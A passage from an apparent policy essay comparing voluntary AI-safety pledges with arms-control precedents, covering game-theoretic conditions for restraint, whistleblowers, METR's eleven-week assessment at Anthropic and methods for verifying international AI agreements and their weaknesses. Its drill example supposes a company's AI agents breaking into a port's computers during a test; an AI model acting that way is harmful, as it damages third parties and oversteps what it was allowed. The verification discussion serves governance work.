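| Verification | Something outsiders can count or measure | Data centres now, their use perhaps later | Evaluators working inside the company | Purchases and publications |
| Shared lists and national law | An agreed threshold and a willing legislature | Good, though consensus slows updates | Good, since a law also covers rivals that promised nothing | Only through suppliers and employers |
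| Secretariat or contact point | A modest budget | Good | Good | Good |
| Joint exercises | A procedure to practise | Good | Good | Little to practise |

### Reciprocity with a larger prize

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, restraint holds if dᵏ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). Here d is the weight a player gives to the next period and k is the number of periods before others detect cheating. The payoffs are T for cheating alone, R for mutual restraint and P for no restraint. The earlier example used T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1. AI probably offers a larger prize for cheating, because a developer that gets ahead can use its models to build the next ones. Raising T to 9 changes the least patience that will sustain a promise:

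| Periods before detection | Threshold for d if T = 5 | Threshold for d if T = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| 8 | 0.92 | 0.96 |

With a d of 0.9, a player now cheats if detection takes three periods, compared with seven under the old payoffs.

Even this may be too optimistic, because it assumes that retaliation cuts the cheat's payoff to 1. A developer with a lasting lead might keep some of its gains after its rivals dropped their own restraint. If it still received 2 in every later period, the threshold for immediate detection would rise to (9 − 3)/(9 − 2), or 0.86. If it still received 3, the threshold would be 1, and no amount of patience would be enough. Reciprocity therefore works much better for promises whose breach a rival can answer before the lead becomes permanent, such as holding back one dangerous capability, than for a promise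 to stop the whole race.

More rivals make the condition harder to meet. Suppose that each of n signatories has a chance q of abandoning the arrangement in any period for its own reasons, and that one departure ends it for everyone. Leaving aside what the others lose in the period of the departure, restraint with detection after one period requires

d(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With d at 0.95 and q at 0.05, the left side is 0.90 for two signatories, 0.77 for five and 0.74 for six. The threshold is 0.75, so adding a sixth signatory is enough to break the arrangement. The arrangements with more members were found to last longer, but they could usually carry on without any one member, as the Proliferation Security Initiative did without Russia. A shared limit on AI would be more fragile if a single company outside it could take the whole market.

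In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed slowing AI development in three steps. He committed Anthropic alone to the first, giving outside evaluators the sort of access employees have. The other two, common limits among companies in democracies and coordination with authoritarian governments, depend on others. He warned that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support. The plan resembles President Bush's approach in 1991, when he announced the cuts he would make anyway and left the rest for negotiation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk both responded favourably, but that is much less than Gorbachev did when he announced Soviet cuts within eight days of Bush's speech.

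The best condition for an individual's pledge is a minimum number of signatories. A researcher who refuses a well-paid job alone loses it, and the employer hires someone else. If several hundred specialists refuse together, the employer may not be able to replace them. A pledge that takes effect only after enough people have signed protects early signers from having to act alone.

### Who would bring the evidence to a review

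The Helsinki reviews relied on citizens who documented their own governments' conduct. The AI equivalents are the employees who see the training runs, test results and release decisions. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), in which they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing automated AI research. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic. They made no commitments themselves, so the statement is not an AI pledge, but it suggests that many insiders would take an interest in a review.

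Signing a statement that senior colleagues support is much safer than reporting that one's employer has broken a pledge. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists the suppression of whistleblowers among the reported failings of leading AI companies. The California law on safety frameworks forbids large developers from punishing certain safety staff who tell the authorities about a catastrophic danger. An employee whose only complaint was a broken voluntary pledge would have less protection. A pledge could fill part of this gap if the company promised in it not to retaliate and named an outside recipient for confidential reports.

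Such a promise would not help an engineer in a state that imprisons its critics. Baker and colleagues consider ways to protect whistleblowers from governments, but the history of the Moscow Helsinki Group is discouraging. A review between the United States and China would therefore get much more evidence from insiders about American companies than Chinese ones, and the US government might reasonably object.

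Researchers could adopt these features most easily. The protein designers already promise to report concerning practices, so each signatory is a potential monitor, and scientists in a small field already meet at conferences. A junior scientist might still hesitate to report the head of her laboratory, so here too the reports should go to somebody outside the institution.

Someone also has to present the evidence and get the accused party to respond. At the Belgrade and Madrid review meetings, governments had a motive to raise cases against one another, and they did. Rival AI companies have the motive and the expertise to do the same, but outsiders would suspect them of using the review to damage a competitor. An independent evaluator would be more credible, but it would need access to the evidence.

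### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders can count missile silos in satellite images, but an AI model is a file that fits on a few disks and can be copied without trace. Training a leading model is harder to hide, since it occupies thousands of specialised chips for months in buildings that use a great deal of electricity. But a satellite image of a data centre reveals about as little about the model inside as an image of a silo does about the number of warheads on the missile, so checking either requires inspectors on site.

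The fullest attempt so far took place at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR, the independent evaluator, contributed the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, who held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data. It adds that METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. According to METR's report, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the data covered several training stages, the computing power used in each, the scores of unreleased models and forecasts for a future one.

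METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, although it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. It thought AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent. Anyone verifying a promise to slow down would need this kind of measurement, though METR was not checking a pledge. Faster progress also makes the detection delay matter more, because a breach hidden for six months at twice the earlier speed would bring as much progress as a year did before.

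According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the public could see only part of the evidence because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that redactions existed and whether its findings depended on them. It published a table of what it could not discuss, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Readers therefore know what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement about what the missing evidence shows.

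Access still revealed something that the company's own publications had not. In its public risk report of August, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which the company called it plausible that the pace had more than doubled overall. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but thought those models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold. On 10 November, five days after METR published, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models rather than on what it had observed. The timing suggests that outside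 scrutiny had some effect, though the company may have been about to disclose this anyway.

METR had much less power than a Stockholm inspector. Under the Stockholm rules, Norway could have chosen where in the Soviet Union to look, and Moscow could not have edited Norway's report. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and midway through the work it dropped a planned check of how it divides computing power between improving its models and making them safe. The arrangement was closer to the Helsinki system of 1975, in which the host decided whether to invite observers. METR acknowledged that it might lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It also disclosed that one team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed this person's work.

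Companies do not always redact so much. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it removed nothing. Rivals will evidently accept the same inspector, since earlier that year Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models in a single pilot, which produced the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The acceleration study was probably harder because evidence about a company's pace is also what a competitor would most like to have.

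One remedy is to give the full report to a reader who cannot compete with the company. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see it, by subpoena if necessary. A government office with security clearance could routinely review such reports and tell the public whether it agreed with the evaluator. The company would run some risk of a leak, and the public would have to trust two institutions instead of one, but the office, unlike the evaluator, would not depend on the company to invite it back.

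### Proposals for checking agreements between states

A government would hardly let a rival's evaluators read its training data. Baker and colleagues therefore look for ways to check rules on large-scale AI without exposing models, data or code. They describe six methods, each of which could in principle provide separate evidence:

| Method | How it would work | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips record traces of what they compute | Unsolved technical problems, and suppliers that a rival may not trust |
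| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much computing took place | Needs separate trusted computers for the analysis |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations confidentially | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
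| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spies, intercepts and hacking | Hard to show to third parties |

The sensor method works like an audit. A developer declares its training runs, and inspectors repeat parts of them on a small cluster of trusted computers to confirm that they produce the declared results. Meter readings give an estimate of how much computing the whole data centre did. If the declared runs account for only 80 per cent of that total, the developer has to explain the other 20 per cent, which may be a customer's harmless work or a hidden model. Inspectors also need to establish that there are no secret data centres, and would rely partly on intelligence to do so.

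Whistleblowers and interviews need no new hardware, so governments could use them soonest. If each person on a secret project had a 1 per cent chance of reporting it, independently of the others, there would be a 63 per cent chance of at least one report from a project of 100 people. With 20 people, the chance would fall to 18 per cent. As AI takes over more of the research, a secret project may need fewer people, so this method could become less effective when states most want it.

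Baker and colleagues expect methods that use chips and external devices to remain open to evasion until research makes substantial progress. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are more hopeful because physical inspection of data centres can often substitute for technology that doesn't exist yet. They are probably right, but inspection replaces an engineering problem with a political one, because states must agree to admit inspectors. The Soviet Union took eleven years after Helsinki to accept inspectors at a military exercise, which contains far fewer commercial secrets than a data centre.

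Counting chips would also miss some AI progress. METR was confident that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in its training compute. Developers could therefore comply with a limit on computing power while their models improved twice as fast as before. Baker and colleagues concede that verifying a technical rule doesn't establish whether the rule achieves its purpose.

### Lists, laws, a contact office and drills

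The missile regime translated a broad aim into specific limits on payload and range, which its members then wrote into national law. A similar list for AI would name capabilities, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon, along with the test for each and the safeguards a developer must apply. The list would need updating at least once a year because tests go out of date. Even the benchmarks Anthropic uses to track progress are increasingly saturated, meaning that models score too close to the maximum to be told apart.

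Russia's vetoes in the export control regimes suggest that frequent updates would be hard under a consensus rule. Signatories could instead agree that each new list applies to everyone who does not publicly object within, say, 60 days. Objectors would be exempt from the new entries, so signatories' commitments would differ, but a single objector could no longer block an update for the rest. This would work for companies and for friendly governments, but the United States and China would probably insist on agreeing to each entry.

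The regime's no-undercut policy may be worth copying too. If one AI company closes the account of a customer who seems to be designing a pathogen, the customer can open another with a competitor the same day. Companies could prevent this by telling one another about such closures, but that would reduce customers' privacy and could exclude innocent people because of one company's mistake.

Turning a pledge into law extends it to companies that refused to make it, which no voluntary feature can do. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six AI companies agreed on a voluntary accord covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu 2026) characterised the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. The White House is considering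 making the terms binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation on five subjects: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on how fast AI may improve itself, and the pace of the leading models. Anthropic says it has taken first steps toward following this framework voluntarily. A pledge can serve as a trial run for a law, because legislators learn what an audit costs before they require one. But a law applies only within a country's borders, and the government that wrote it can relax it, as the United States did with large drones.

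A contact office would be the cheapest addition. Two or three people could keep dated copies of every pledge, collect reports, answer questions and publish the date of the next meeting. The archive alone would be valuable for company pledges, because a company can rewrite its framework quickly. Several signatories should share the cost so that the office doesn't depend on a single sponsor.

Joint drills would suit the US–China incident channel especially well, since neither government has defined what counts as an incident. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis. In a drill modelled on the Proliferation Security Initiative's table-top exercises, officials could work through an invented case in which an American company's agents break into a Chinese port's computers during a test. They would have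 to decide who calls whom, how soon, and what the caller may disclose. Company staff should take part, because they would probably know about the incident hours before either government. Each side would reveal a little about how it detects intrusions, so the first scenarios should be simple.

### Redesigning the protein designers' promise

The promise to buy DNA only from suppliers that screen their orders is a good candidate for redesign, because it concerns an act that leaves a receipt. A new version might read:

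*From 1 July 2027 my laboratory will order synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen every order to the standard named below. This promise takes effect when 100 heads of laboratories have signed it, and lapses if fewer than 100 remain at the yearly count. Each January I will report how many orders we placed, with which suppliers, and any exceptions. The convenor will publish the reports and the names of signatories who have not sent one. Each year an outside reviewer will choose 20 laboratories by lot and compare their reports with their purchasing records.*

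Each addition guards against a failure that has damaged an earlier commitment:

| Addition | Failure it guards against | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| A dated act | Nobody can tell when a signatory has broken the promise | Signatories lose room for interpretation, so some will not sign |
| A condition on others | Careful laboratories bear a cost that others avoid | The promise may never take effect, and later departures can end it |
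| Yearly reports | The promise falls quietly into disuse, as the exchange of reports on the 1991 initiatives did | Perhaps a day's work a year for each laboratory |
| A named convenor | Nobody calls the next meeting or notices a missing report | Part of a salary, and some dependence on whoever pays it |
| An outside check | Signatories report what they wish were true | Reviewers' time, and access to confidential purchasing records |

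The Institute for Protein Design could act as convenor, since it organised the original meeting. It should not also be the reviewer, because its own laboratories could be drawn for review.

Twenty checks a year would be enough to make false reports risky. With 170 signatories, each laboratory would have a 12 per cent chance of being checked in any year and a 47 per cent chance of being checked at least once in five years. If ten of the 170 were breaking the promise, there would be a 72 per cent chance of checking at least one of them in a given year. The reviewer would still miss an order that a laboratory had paid for in some other way, so the checks would be much better at catching careless laboratories than determined cheats.

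A clause making this pledge conditional on what others do would be the least useful addition, and the organisers could leave it out. Most laboratories can probably change suppliers cheaply, so they have little reason to wait for one another. Such a clause would matter much more for a promise not to publish a powerful design tool, because a scientist who keeps that promise may lose credit to one who breaks it.

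The first report should also cover the year before the promise begins. If nearly every order already went to suppliers that screen, signatories will keep the promise almost every time, but it will have almost no effect on their orders. Organisers could learn more by also requesting the same figures from similar laboratories that have not signed.

The redesign would work less well for the 2018 weapons pledge. Signatories could declare their employers and military funding every year, and a convenor could publish the declarations. But no outside reviewer could examine classified work, and the researchers whose conduct matters most may be legally barred from describing it.

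### Whether states and weapons are the wrong model

A sceptic could object that states differ too much from companies and people for any of this to carry over. States rarely disappear, whereas companies merge or go bankrupt and researchers change jobs. Companies also answer to investors. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the AI race and preparing to go public when its chief executive called for a slower pace, and doubts that the industry should regulate itself at all.

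Some of these differences favour AI pledges. A legislature can order a company to do what it promised, and a court can fine it if it refuses, whereas no higher authority can compel the United States or Russia. Companies also compete for a small number of skilled people, who can leave if their employer breaks its word. Karpf's doubt is well founded for expensive promises, which is a reason to treat them as preparation for law. It applies less to reports and drills, which a company can afford even in a bad year. Job changes weaken pledges made by individuals, but renewing the pledges each year would at least show who still holds to them.

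Another objection is that the technologies aren't comparable, even if the signatories are. Governments own missiles, can count them and use them for little besides threatening one another, whereas private companies own most AI models and more than a billion people use them for ordinary work. The parties to the 1991 initiatives gave up weapons they no longer wanted, but AI developers badly want better models. Amodei himself thinks that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, and he takes his precedent for embedded evaluators from banking, where supervisors work alongside a bank's staff.

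This objection is strong against copying limits on numbers, but much weaker against copying the parts of arms control that never limited anyone's arsenal. The Stockholm rules let armies keep holding exercises as long as they gave notice and admitted inspectors, and the missile regime's list includes many materials with civilian uses. Banking may well be the better model for a company's relations with its own government. But bank supervisors have legal powers that METR lacks, and no supervisor has authority over both American and Chinese developers. For promises between those two countries, arms control is still the closest precedent, including its poor record of restraining a government that has decided to leave.
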